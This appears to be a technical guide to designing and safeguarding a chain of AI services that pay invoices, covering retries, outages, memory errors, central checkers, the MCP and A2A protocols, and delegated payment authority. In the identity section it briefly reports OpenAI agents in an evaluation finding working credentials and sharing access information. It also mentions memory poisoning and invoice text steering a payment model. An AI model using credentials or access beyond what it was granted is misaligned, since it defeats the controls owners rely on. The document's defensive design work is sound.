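| 90% | 9.4 | 94% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 100% | 27 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

The apparent benefit of retrying at every layer in the third row depends on failures being independent, which they are not when the register is overloaded. The extra calls then cause more failures, which cause more retries, and the system moves down the table. On an ordinary day, retrying at a single layer succeeds nearly as often, with much less risk.

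Time limits prevent a caller from waiting indefinitely, but they need to be coordinated across services. If the broker waits ten seconds for each answer, its three attempts take 30 seconds, the checker's take 90 and the orchestrator's take 270. An orchestrator that gives up after 30 seconds starts its second attempt while the checker is still working on the first, and the register uses its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. The orchestrator can avoid this by sending a deadline with the job, so every service below it stops work when the deadline passes. A tight deadline also discards correct answers that arrive late, and AI services vary in how long they take, since a five-page invoice needs more work than a one-page one.

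A retry budget caps retries as a share of ordinary traffic. If each of three layers may add at most 10%, the register receives at most 1.1³ = 1.33 times its normal load, even when every call fails. However, some invoices will fail that another attempt would have saved. Waiting a random and growing interval between attempts also helps, because it keeps callers from all retrying at the same moment.

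A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service. The checker's breaker might open when ten of its last twenty calls to the broker have failed. For the next 30 seconds, the checker doesn't call the broker and immediately tells the orchestrator that the lookup is unavailable. It then lets a single trial call through. If the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes; if it fails, the checker waits another 30 seconds. If a breaker opens too readily, a few chance failures block all calls to the service.

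An ordinary breaker counts time-outs and error messages, so a reader that promptly returns wrong totals will never trip it. The buyer can have the breaker count the validator's rejections too. With the figures above, the validator rejects about four invoices in a hundred in normal use, so if it rejected twelve of the last hundred, the buyer would have good grounds to stop using the reader and look for the cause.

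Agents can also retry in ways that these mechanisms miss. An agent that gets no useful answer may reword its question, call a different tool or hand the task to another agent, and software that looks for repeated requests will count each of these as new. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue shows that such incidents happen but not how often. A limit on the tokens or money a whole job may use across all services stops a loop whatever form it takes. For this to work, every call must carry the job's identifier, and every company must report how much the job has used.

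The number of interventions can give an earlier warning. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hao and colleagues in which failed runs on planning tasks averaged 9.4 routing decisions and successful runs averaged 7.3. Banu's software halts a job when it has too many retries and escalations for its length. The two averages are too close to show that a single job is failing, but a rising average across many jobs would justify investigating.

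Payments need a further precaution. When a payment request times out, the orchestrator can't tell whether the bank has paid, and a second request may pay the supplier twice. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank guarantee at most one payment per number. A repeated request then returns the result of the first. Ordinary software should derive this number from the invoice, because an agent may make up a new one for the second attempt.

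### A supplier that several services share

The reader and the supplier checker come from different providers, but both may rent computing from the same company or reach their customers through the same network. When that company or network fails, both services fail within minutes of each other. The operator may then look for a fault in the orchestrator, because it is the only thing the two services visibly share.

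Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, reports that its network began to fail at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, after engineers changed a database's permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The database then output multiple entries into a file used by Cloudflare's bot-management system, which doubled the file's size. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes from Cloudflare's report, Cloudflare's system distributed the file to every machine in the network. The software that read the file crashed because the new size exceeded its limit.

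ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that affected services returned a server error code while the network connections still worked. A program receiving that code would naturally try again. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that Cloudflare's staff also misread the symptoms at first, suspecting a flood of hostile traffic. OpsTree's *Technical Post-Incident Review* lists ChatGPT among the affected services, so users could lose access to a model that was working normally.

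Cloudflare's bot-management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a visitor is to be a bot. According to a summary by stas-in-ops (2025), the newer version of the company's traffic software crashed, while the older version kept running and gave every request a score of 0. One bad file thus caused a visible failure in the newer version and wrong scores that looked valid in the older one. Any customer whose software relied on the score would have acted on a meaningless number. The summary puts the main recovery at 14:30 and full recovery at 17:06.

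Validation would also have helped here, because software could have checked the new file against the size limit before distributing it and kept the old one if the check failed. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health during the release and automatically reverses harmful changes. However, gradual release also delays urgent corrections.

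A buyer can arrange a fallback from another supplier, but it needs to check what the two suppliers share. If two readers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If both depend on the same host and the host causes all their downtime, they will be down together for about 44 hours a year. Errors can also be correlated between models, and choosing a different brand does not alone protect against shared outages or shared errors.

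A fallback also needs its own contract and tests, and permission to handle the buyer's data. If the second reader is right on 94% of invoices instead of 97%, switching to it lowers the whole chain's expected success from 93.6% to 90.7%. During a large outage, many other customers will switch at the same time and may overload the second supplier. A buyer who routinely sends the second supplier a small share of invoices will at least know that the connection works and how accurate the reader is.

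Waiting is often the cheapest fallback. An invoice due in two weeks can sit in a queue through an outage of several hours if the orchestrator stores it safely and releases the backlog slowly when the service returns. An agent answering customers by telephone can't wait that long, so its operator has more reason to pay for a second supplier.

### A false record in shared memory

The other faults usually end when someone repairs the service that caused them, but a false record stays in memory. If the orchestrator has stored the wrong bank account number for a supplier, replacing the reader that misread it or restarting the system will not correct the record.

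The error is hard to see because every job agrees with the record. When the reader returns the right account from the next invoice, the validator rejects it because it differs from the supplier record. To the operator, the reader seems to have suddenly become unreliable with one supplier. If the operator responds by giving the record priority over the invoice, the error becomes permanent.

The first remedy is to control what enters memory. The orchestrator may keep the reader's output for the current job, but it should not add an account number to the shared supplier record until someone has confirmed it with the supplier. Each record should also carry its source, so the validator can tell whether a figure came from a signed form or from another model's summary. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, point out that attackers exploit persistent memory, since agents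 retain corrupted information and act on it.

Banu recommends storing both the date each fact became true and the date the system recorded it. Suppose the orchestrator stores the wrong account for the supplier on 3 March and a clerk discovers the error on 20 March. The supplier has used the correct account since January, so the clerk adds a correction, valid from January and recorded on 20 March, and leaves the old entry in place. The buyer can then check which account the system had on record on 10 March and list every payment made based on the false record, though recovering the money is a separate task. If the clerk had overwritten the old entry, that list would be much harder to produce.

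Banu also cites a system by Lin and colleagues that tests its memory after each session by generating questions about what it should have stored, and repairs any failures immediately. This finds facts that the system lost or garbled, but it can't find a false claim that the system stored correctly, because the expected answer comes from the same session. Only an outside source, such as the supplier's confirmation, can correct that. All of this upkeep adds tokens and delay to every job.

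### What a central checker adds

The buyer could let each service check what it receives, or send everything through one central checker. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

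| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Trace-level error amplification | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
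| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that also exchange messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures from the tokens in execution records, as a measure of the additional work that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper also defines a task-level measure, the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of the single agent, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for a central checker. Because independent agents exchange no messages, the 17.2 also cannot describe an error passing from one agent to the next. It reflects errors that reach the combined answer unchecked.

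Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success in each configuration. Error amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658), but this test was weak because they used one constant value per arrangement, so the 260 configurations contain only five different amplification values. The full model accounted for about 37% of the variation in configurations it had not been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler model that used only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little.

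The kind of task mattered far more. On financial analysis, a central orchestrator raised success by 80.8% relative to a single agent, from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered success by 70.0%, from 56.8% to 17.0%, and a central orchestrator halved it. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, using several agents lowered success by 0.3%. Agents could research parts of the financial questions in parallel, but each step in the game depended on the one before. Paying an invoice is also a strict sequence, which is a reason not to add agents merely to discuss each step.

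Arrangements with some form of verification reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, where the answers were structured numbers and therefore easier to verify. This result is more encouraging for invoices. The fitted model was less successful with newer AI models. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for each of the three that Kim and colleagues held back for testing. With two of the three, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent.

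Huang and colleagues came closer to the buyer's problem by planting a fault and measuring the damage. They either rewrote one agent's role so that it made subtle errors or altered its messages on the way to the others. The six systems they tested ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. Averaged over programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups and 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent ranks above the others. This order held for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives different drops for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%.

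The comparison also favours the hierarchy because the planted fault was always in an agent that did the work, never in the judge or critic above it. The agent at the top also saw several versions of the answer, so part of the protection may come from having alternatives rather than from having a central agent. In a separate test on programming tasks, Huang and colleagues put the fault in the agent that gives the instructions. One system scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer, and another scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant.

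### When the checker itself fails

A checker that is unavailable 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If every payment must pass through it, the buyer must decide in advance whether payments stop during those hours or go through unchecked. Letting them through keeps the business running but removes the protection without any visible sign. Stopping is usually better for payments, but continuing without the checker may be acceptable for a service that only suggests a reply to a customer.

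A second copy of the checker protects against a broken machine but not against a bad rule, because both copies apply the same rule. If that rule wrongly treats a supplier's old account as current, both copies will approve every payment to it, and later services will accept those payments because they have been checked.

Huang and colleagues tested central and distributed checks in a chain of three programming agents. A faulty coder reduced the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The researchers then added a central inspector, which intercepts and corrects every message, and told the existing agents to challenge one another's work. Together, the two measures raised the score to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The inspector alone worked better against the faulty coder than the challenges alone. When the researchers altered the coder's messages instead, the challenges worked better, raising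 the score from 40.9 to 72.0, compared with 67.7 for the inspector. When there was no fault, the challenges lowered the score by 1.6 points.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also describes a failure of peer checking, in which agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, debating agents did about as well on average as agents under an orchestrator, so buyers need not expect to lose much accuracy by avoiding a single point of failure.

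An orchestrator's capability may matter less than that of the services it coordinates. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same developer on a web-research benchmark. Success rates for three developers' models were 21%, 42% and 23% when the weak model orchestrated and the strong one did the research, and 19%, 37% and 18% when the roles were reversed. These differences are small, and a weak orchestrator is not the same as a faulty one, but they suggest that a buyer should not spend less on the models doing the research to pay for a stronger orchestrator that checks their work.

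For the invoice chain, a reasonable design combines both approaches. Each service checks the format and limits of what it receives, so the payment agent still has some protection if the central checker fails. The central checker compares the invoice with the purchase order and the confirmed supplier record, which only the buyer holds. Ordinary software can do most of these checks.

A person should approve the few payments that these checks cannot settle. Approving all 1,000 invoices at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and a clerk who finds nothing wrong in most of them may stop looking closely. Approval is worth the clerk's time when a bank account is new or has changed, when the amount differs from the order, or when two services disagree. The clerk needs the original invoice and a telephone number from the confirmed supplier record, because a clerk who sees only the orchestrator's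 summary will approve any error in it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that checks at the boundaries between components must bring the consequences to someone who can act on them, so the clerk also needs the power to stop further payments to that supplier. If the clerk is away, the payment should wait for a deputy rather than go through automatically after a time limit.

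## Choosing and checking the interfaces between services

An interface is the agreed form and meaning of what passes between two services. Two services can use the same form but interpret it differently, so a buyer should check four levels of interoperability separately.

| Level | What the buyer needs | How it can fail | What MCP and A2A cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The request reaches the right service and the answer comes back | The orchestrator calls an address that has moved | Nearly all of it |
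| Format | The receiving software can divide the message into fields | A program looks for a field that no longer exists | The outer message; checked fields for the content are partly optional |
| Meaning | Both sides read a field in the same way | One side's "total" is the sum before discount, the other's is the amount due | The protocol's own terms only |
| Rules | Both sides agree on what each must do next | The orchestrator repeats a request and the bank pays twice | Task states, errors and cancellation, but not business rules |

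The confusion between 4,800 and 4.800 was a failure of meaning.

### Calling the document reader through MCP

In MCP's terms, the orchestrator is a client, and the program that offers it tools is a server. Suppose the document reader's provider runs an MCP server with a tool called `read_invoice`. The orchestrator first requests the list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a prose description and an input schema, which specifies the fields the tool expects in machine-readable form. The orchestrator's language model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the orchestrator calls that tool with the invoice attached.

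Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules (*Tools*, 2026), the server marks its result either as complete or as needing more input, such as a missing page. If more input is needed, the orchestrator repeats the call with the missing item attached. If the call fails because of a bad date or a value out of range, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the request.

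The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening exchange between client and server. Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the model sends back with the next call. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this works better than the old hidden sessions because the model can see the identifier. However, the model also has to copy the identifier correctly, so ordinary software in the orchestrator should do the copying for anything that leads to a payment.

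MCP largely leaves it to implementers to check results. Output schemas are optional. If a tool has one, the server must follow it, but the client only "should" check results against it. Even then, the check can miss a wrong unit. In the specification's weather example, one tool returns the temperature as a number, and only the field's prose description gives the unit as Celsius. Another example on the same page reports 72°F. If a server sent that 72 in the Celsius field, it would pass the check.

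The buyer can ask the reader's provider to make the schema require amounts in whole cents, as the contract does, and to add a currency field that accepts only "EUR". Since July, MCP has allowed the full vocabulary of the current JSON Schema standard, including ranges, lists of permitted values and conditions.

The July version also affects retries. If the connection breaks during a call, the client loses the answer and must send the call again under a new request number, so the server can't use that number to recognise the repeat. Reading an invoice twice does little harm, but a tool that moves money needs the payment number as an argument so that the server can detect a repeated payment.

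### Handing the payment to the bank's agent through A2A

*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the A2A protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees a description of the agent and a task's progress, but not the agent's model, tools or plans. That suits the bank, which won't show the buyer how its payment agent works.

The bank publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card contains the agent's name, descriptions of its skills, login instructions, and a list of the addresses and protocol versions clients can use to reach it. The orchestrator uses the first entry in the list that it supports. In Ghumare's sample card, each skill has a name, a description, tags, example requests and the types of content it handles. Software can't tell from these fields whether "pays invoices" includes checking who owns the account.

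The orchestrator then sends a message with the amount, the account and the due date. The agent may answer with a task, which has an identifier and a state, or with only a message. A reply of "payment sent" gives the buyer no task to check later, so the contract should require a task for every payment.

A task can be in one of nine states. Two mean that work is under way (submitted and working), two that the agent is waiting for input or authorisation, and four that the task is over (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected). The ninth is a placeholder for an unspecified state. The orchestrator can ask for the state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the bank posts them. If a payment takes two days and the orchestrator asks once a minute, it will send 2,880 requests to detect perhaps four changes. Posted updates avoid that traffic, but the receiving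 program must be able to handle duplicates. When the task is over, the orchestrator receives its output, such as a payment confirmation, as what A2A calls an artifact.

A2A's specification gives contradictory rules for when the first answer should arrive. Its description of sending a message requires the agent to return a task or a message immediately, but its description of the settings requires the agent, by default, to wait until the task has finished or needs something from the client. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and suspects that it causes many time-outs. The buyer should explicitly set whether the agent waits and test what the bank's agent does.

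The rules on duplicates matter more for payments. The specification allows an agent to detect repeated messages by their identifiers but does not require it. The agent also creates the task identifier, so if its first response is lost, the orchestrator has no identifier with which to look up the task. Version 1.0 partly solves this by letting a client list its tasks. Before repeating a payment request, the orchestrator can request all tasks updated since the first attempt and search their history for the invoice number. The bank may still be creating the first task when the orchestrator checks, so the unique payment number remains necessary.

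A request to cancel a task can fail. The agent may reply that the task has already finished or that it can't stop at this stage. The bank's contract determines whether cancelling a task also recalls money that has left the account.

### When one side changes version

A2A's version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, changed the message format. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists the removal of the `kind` field, which told the receiver what type of object it was reading. The name of the field that holds the object now indicates its type. The names of the states also changed.

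| Part of a status update | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | `"kind": "status-update"` | a field named `statusUpdate` |
| Work under way | `"working"` | `"TASK_STATE_WORKING"` |
| Work finished | `"completed"` | `"TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"` |
| Last update | `"final": true` | no field; the stream closes |

Suppose the buyer updates the orchestrator's A2A library, and the bank's agent starts to answer in the new format. The bank also posts status updates to a small program in the accounts department that marks invoices as paid. That program was written in 2025, and nobody remembers to update it.

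If the program is strict, it stops with an error at the first message, because `kind` is missing. The clerks lose an hour, but the books stay correct. A more tolerant program treats a message without `kind` as one it doesn't need and skips it. It skips every later message too, so the invoice stays open in the books after the bank has paid it. If the accounts software automatically resubmits overdue invoices under a new payment number, the supplier gets paid twice.

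A programmer who notices the problem may fix the missing `kind` and overlook the states. A program that treats every state except "working" as finished will then mark the invoice as paid when it receives `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, before any money has moved. If it instead treats every state except "completed" as unfinished, it will wait forever. Raising an error on any unrecognized state is safer, although a harmless new state will then also stop the program.

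A2A has a rule meant to prevent such mismatches. Every request from a 1.0 client must name its protocol version, and an agent must treat a request that names no version as version 0.3 and either answer in the 0.3 format or return an error. But the rule protects only the program that makes the request, and here a different program reads the updates.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a test published on a Google developer forum, tried old and new clients with three kinds of server.

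| Client | Server 0.3 | Server 1.0, default settings | Server 1.0, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | works | fails | works |
| 1.0 | works | works | works |

The one failure occurred before the client sent any message. The old client looked for the agent's address in the Agent Card's `url` field, but version 1.0 had moved that field into the list of interfaces. Compatibility with old clients is off by default, so if a bank upgrades without changing any settings, old clients will be unable to connect.

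The test is too narrow to support the claim of complete backward compatibility. Its agent only returned a fixed greeting as a direct message. It never created a task, so no client had to read `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, follow a task's status or cancel a task. Both sides also used the official Python library, whereas the accounts program has its own parser.

### Conformance tests and staged migration

A conformance test sends a service prescribed requests and checks its answers against the specification. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project ranks its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, partly by such tests. According to the project's *21 posts tagged mcp*, the Ruby SDK reached the top tier with a 100% pass rate on both versions that the project scores. The score covers only the library, so a service built with it can still return the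 wrong field.

Conformance tests also depend on how clear the specification is. In *Discussion* (2026), a developer asked whether the version header in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may list several versions or only one. The developer had seen Claude Code, Codex and Gemini list several, and a server that expects one could reject all three clients. Under the protocol's current text on versions, each request declares the version it is using and repeats that value in the header. A test written before that clarification could have failed either the clients or the server, depending on how its author read the specification.

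For the invoice chain, the buyer should also run its own tests. It can record one real message of every type in both A2A versions, including errors and all the states that end a task, and feed them to every program that reads such messages. Replaying the new status update to the 2025 accounts program would have exposed the fault before the bank paid anything. A test that only starts the software will miss faults that appear later, while it runs. For example, Ghumare notes that version 0.3 allowed an agent to mix direct messages with task updates, but version 1.0 raises an error.

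Staged migration keeps both versions running while each party upgrades. The bank first lists both in its Agent Card and switches on compatibility. It then tells its customers, who replace any stored copies of the old card. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform, for example, keeps its own copy of each card, which someone has to update. Each customer upgrades its clients one at a time, and the bank counts the requests that still use version 0.3. It should switch off the old version only after a month-end passes with no such requests, because some accounting programs run only once a month.

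The specification's date alone isn't enough to schedule all this, because A2A has SDKs in six languages and they are released at different times. In the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare points out that the JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

MCP's July release needs the same care, because older servers still rely on the opening exchange that the new version dropped. The Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* describes the choices in the TypeScript SDK. In automatic mode, a client tries the new version and falls back to the old exchange if the server supports only that. A client pinned to the new version will not connect to such a server. Automatic mode is useful during the months of migration, while pinning suits a buyer that has tested only the new version and would rather have a payment stop than run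 over an untested connection. MCP's maintainers now keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, or at least ninety days in exceptional cases.

### How the standards came about

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from a US research programme in the early 1990s, labelled each message with a verb such as "ask" or "tell" and identified the vocabulary needed to interpret its content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body founded in 1996, followed with FIPA-ACL, which defined each verb in formal logic. Roughly, an agent may "inform" another of a statement only if it believes the statement and intends the other to believe it.

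Wooldridge, in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), and Singh, in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), objected that an outside observer cannot check such a condition, because the observer sees the messages but not what the program believes, and a program may have nothing that counts as a belief. Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create in public. The proposal still helps with language models. For example, the message "The register listed this company number as active at 10:02 today" commits the checker to something the buyer can look up, whereas "The supplier appears to be in good standing" reports only the checker's opinion.

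FIPA also specified fixed sequences of messages, such as a request, then an agreement or refusal, then a result. Anyone with the message record can check whether both sides followed the sequence. A2A's task states resemble these sequences more than they resemble FIPA's logic of beliefs.

Ecma International, which publishes the JavaScript standard, took nearly the opposite approach to meaning. Its standards for a Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), published in December 2025, define a common message envelope and ways to transmit it, but allow the content to be in ordinary language. Services can then exchange messages without first agreeing on a vocabulary, but each receiving model has to infer what the messages mean.

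Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A in August 2025. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) both report the move. The two protocols remain separate projects.

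### Should everyone use the same standard?

A common standard reduces the work of connecting services. If ten services connect to one another through custom code, somebody has to write and maintain up to 45 connections. With a common standard, each service needs one implementation. The Agentic AI Foundation says that engineers in supply chains and finance kept rebuilding custom connections for each new vendor. Axios adds that common protocols could let companies choose providers by price or performance. A common standard also helps auditors, because one tool can read every service's messages and one set of tests can serve all the services.

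The cost argument applies mainly to whether messages arrive and how they are formatted. If the buyer replaces its document reader with another MCP server, the new tool may use different field names and define the total differently. Connecting it takes little work, but the buyer still has to map the fields and measure the error rate again.

A flaw in a shared standard also affects everyone who uses it. The July release of MCP fixed a flaw in the login procedure that could make a client confuse one authorisation server with another. Every client that had correctly followed the earlier rules could have been exposed. With a common standard, one correction can reach everyone, but only as fast as the SDKs and their users adopt it. Two custom interfaces are less likely to share a flaw, but fewer people look for flaws in each.

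Neutral stewardship partly addresses the worry about lock-in. The foundation argues that no single vendor controls A2A, whose more than 150 supporting organisations include direct competitors. But a vendor can still lock in customers through extensions, which add functions to the core protocol. An A2A agent may require an extension and must then reject clients that don't support it, so the buyer and the bank may both use A2A 1.0 and still be unable to work together. Before signing, the buyer should ask which extensions the service requires and whether any other provider supports them.

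Critics also worry about fixing a design too early, and the protocols' short history partly supports them. MCP dropped its sessions within two years, and Ghumare writes that almost everything in the A2A guides of 2025, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. A law prescribing the 2025 versions would have locked in designs that their maintainers have since abandoned. Yet the maintainers learned what to change because many people were using the same design. MCP's main SDKs now see close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement, although downloads are a better measure of how widely the SDKs have spread than of how many connections work.

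Treating the levels separately reduces the disagreement. The buyer gains a lot from using standards for message delivery and format, and can replace those parts later at a known cost. For meaning, it is better to use definitions from the relevant trade than to wait for a universal agent vocabulary. For example, EN 16931, the European standard for electronic invoices, already distinguishes the invoice total with tax from the amount due for payment. A schema can refer to those definitions whichever protocol carries it.

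### Why two conforming services can still misunderstand each other

Suppose the orchestrator and the bank's agent both pass every conformance test. The orchestrator asks for a payment of 4,800 euros by 30 June. The agent places the transfer in the bank's queue and sets the task's status to "completed", because its provider defines the task as accepting a valid instruction. The buyer's software takes this to mean that the supplier has the money and closes the invoice. Two days later the transfer comes back because the supplier's account no longer exists.

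Neither side has broken a rule of A2A. The protocol defines "completed" as a state of the task, and the parties never agreed on what the task was. A2A also has no state for a completed task that later turns out to have failed, so the bank has to report the returned transfer some other way, and the buyer has to be listening for that report.

Version numbers don't protect against this because they identify the protocol, not the service behind it. An MCP server can change a tool's prose description without changing its schema. The orchestrator's model chooses tools based on those descriptions, so the edit can change which tool it calls. Rabanser and colleagues found that several models did worse after a harmless rewording, which suggests that such edits need testing too.

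The buyer and the bank can settle much of this in the service contract by defining "completed" for a payment and naming the message that reports a returned transfer. They can also agree on the expected outcomes of test cases, such as an invoice with a discount, a credit note, a closed account, and the same request sent twice. Both run these tests before they connect and after every change.

The agent can also send back its interpretation of an instruction before it acts. It puts the task into the state that asks for input and returns the amount, currency, account and date as typed fields. The buyer's ordinary software then compares these with the purchase order and the confirmed supplier record. This readback adds one exchange per payment and catches only disagreements about the fields it contains. If no field specifies who pays the transfer fee, the supplier may receive 4,785 euros instead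 of 4,800, and the buyer will learn of the shortfall when the supplier sends a reminder for the remaining 15 euros.

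## Giving each service an identity and limited authority

Even when the buyer and the bank agree on what a payment of 4,800 euros means, the bank must decide whether to accept the request. Authentication establishes which person or service is making the request, and authorisation establishes what that party may do. Delegation, in which one service gives another the authority to act for it or for its user, causes most of the difficulty in a composed system because a request often passes through several services before it reaches the one that can act on it.

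The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, reports that people now commonly do this with personal and company accounts. The agent can then reach everything the employee can. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that a log may show the employee's account but not whether the employee or the agent acted.

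An agent should have its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person also attach that person's identity to each request, so that it can do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do. An agent with a standing job for the company, such as sorting support tickets, can run under its own identity alone, with permissions limited to that job.

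### Following one permission through the invoice chain

A manager in the buyer's accounts department permits one payment of up to 5,000 euros to one supplier today. The manager logs in to the company's authorisation server, a program that records the permission and issues a token. A token is a short data record that the server signs with its private key. The bank holds the matching public key, so it can confirm that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it.

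| Part of the token | In this job | What the bank checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | The buyer's authorisation server | The signature is valid, and the bank has agreed to trust this server |
| User | A reference number for the manager | The manager may approve payments from this account |
| Acting services | The orchestrator, then the payment agent | The bank knows both, and the payment agent sent the request |
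| Intended recipient | The bank's payment system | The token names this system |
| Action and limits | One payment, at most 5,000 euros, to the account in the confirmed supplier record | The request stays within every limit |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight, with the time zone | The time has not passed |
| Holder's key | The payment agent's public key | The sender can prove that it has the matching private key |
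| Grant number | The same on every token that comes from this permission | No earlier payment has used it |

Before any money moves, ordinary software in the bank's payment system should make these checks rather than the payment agent's language model, because text in an invoice could influence the model's answer.

Anyone who gets a copy of a token can use it, unless using it also requires the holder's key. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face and shared access information with one another. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a key.

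The orchestrator asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for each service instead of passing on the manager's token. The reader's token lets it open one file for five minutes, and the checker's lets it look up one company. Once the reader has returned the amount, the payment agent gets a token to pay 4,800 euros to the supplier's account for that invoice number. The server compares each request with the manager's permission and refuses anything wider, such as a payment of 5,200 euros or one to a different account.

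This only works if the permission can express such limits. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program use an account on another service, traditionally describes permissions with broad labels such as "make payments". NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can specify an amount and a recipient. Both the authorisation server and the bank have to support it.

A service can also narrow a token without contacting the server. Birgisson and colleagues at Google described one method in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses a keyed hash, a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer keeps a secret key K and computes

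s₀ = H(K, grant number)

To limit the payment, the orchestrator adds the restriction to the token and replaces s₀ with

s₁ = H(s₀, "at most 4,800 euros")

The payment agent receives s₁ and can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove the limit, because that would require s₀, which it can't compute from s₁. Only a party that knows K can check the resulting token, so the bank would have to issue the original token itself or ask the issuer to check each token it receives.

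Limiting the amount of each token does not limit the total spent. An orchestrator could obtain two tokens for 4,800 euros each, both within the manager's limit of 5,000, and spend 9,600. A signature can't prevent this, because it stays valid however often somebody presents it. The bank has to record each grant number it has paid against and refuse a second payment against the same number.

The layout of the system determines how many services handle the permission. In a chain, the permission to pay passes through the reader and the checker, although neither needs to pay anyone. In a hub, the orchestrator sends it directly to the payment agent. A buyer who must use a chain can tie the permission token to the payment agent's key, so the other services can pass it on but not use it.

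### The confused deputy

A service with valid authority can be led to use it for someone who is not entitled to it. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In his example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to change them.

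In the invoice chain, a warehouse worker who is not authorized to approve payments could ask the orchestrator to pay a friend's invoice. The orchestrator sends the request to the bank under its own identity. The bank checks only the last caller, finds that the buyer's orchestrator is authorized to make payments, and pays the invoice.

The bank checked only that the orchestrator was allowed to make the payment. It should also have checked that the person behind the request was allowed to make it. The worker is not allowed to make payments, so the bank would have refused. To make this check, the bank needs proof of who made the request. A name filled in by the orchestrator is not enough, because a manipulated orchestrator can fill in the manager's name. The authorisation server has to sign the name of the person making the request after that person logs in.

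A confused deputy is also hard to notice afterwards. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In the agencies' example, an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity, and the resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

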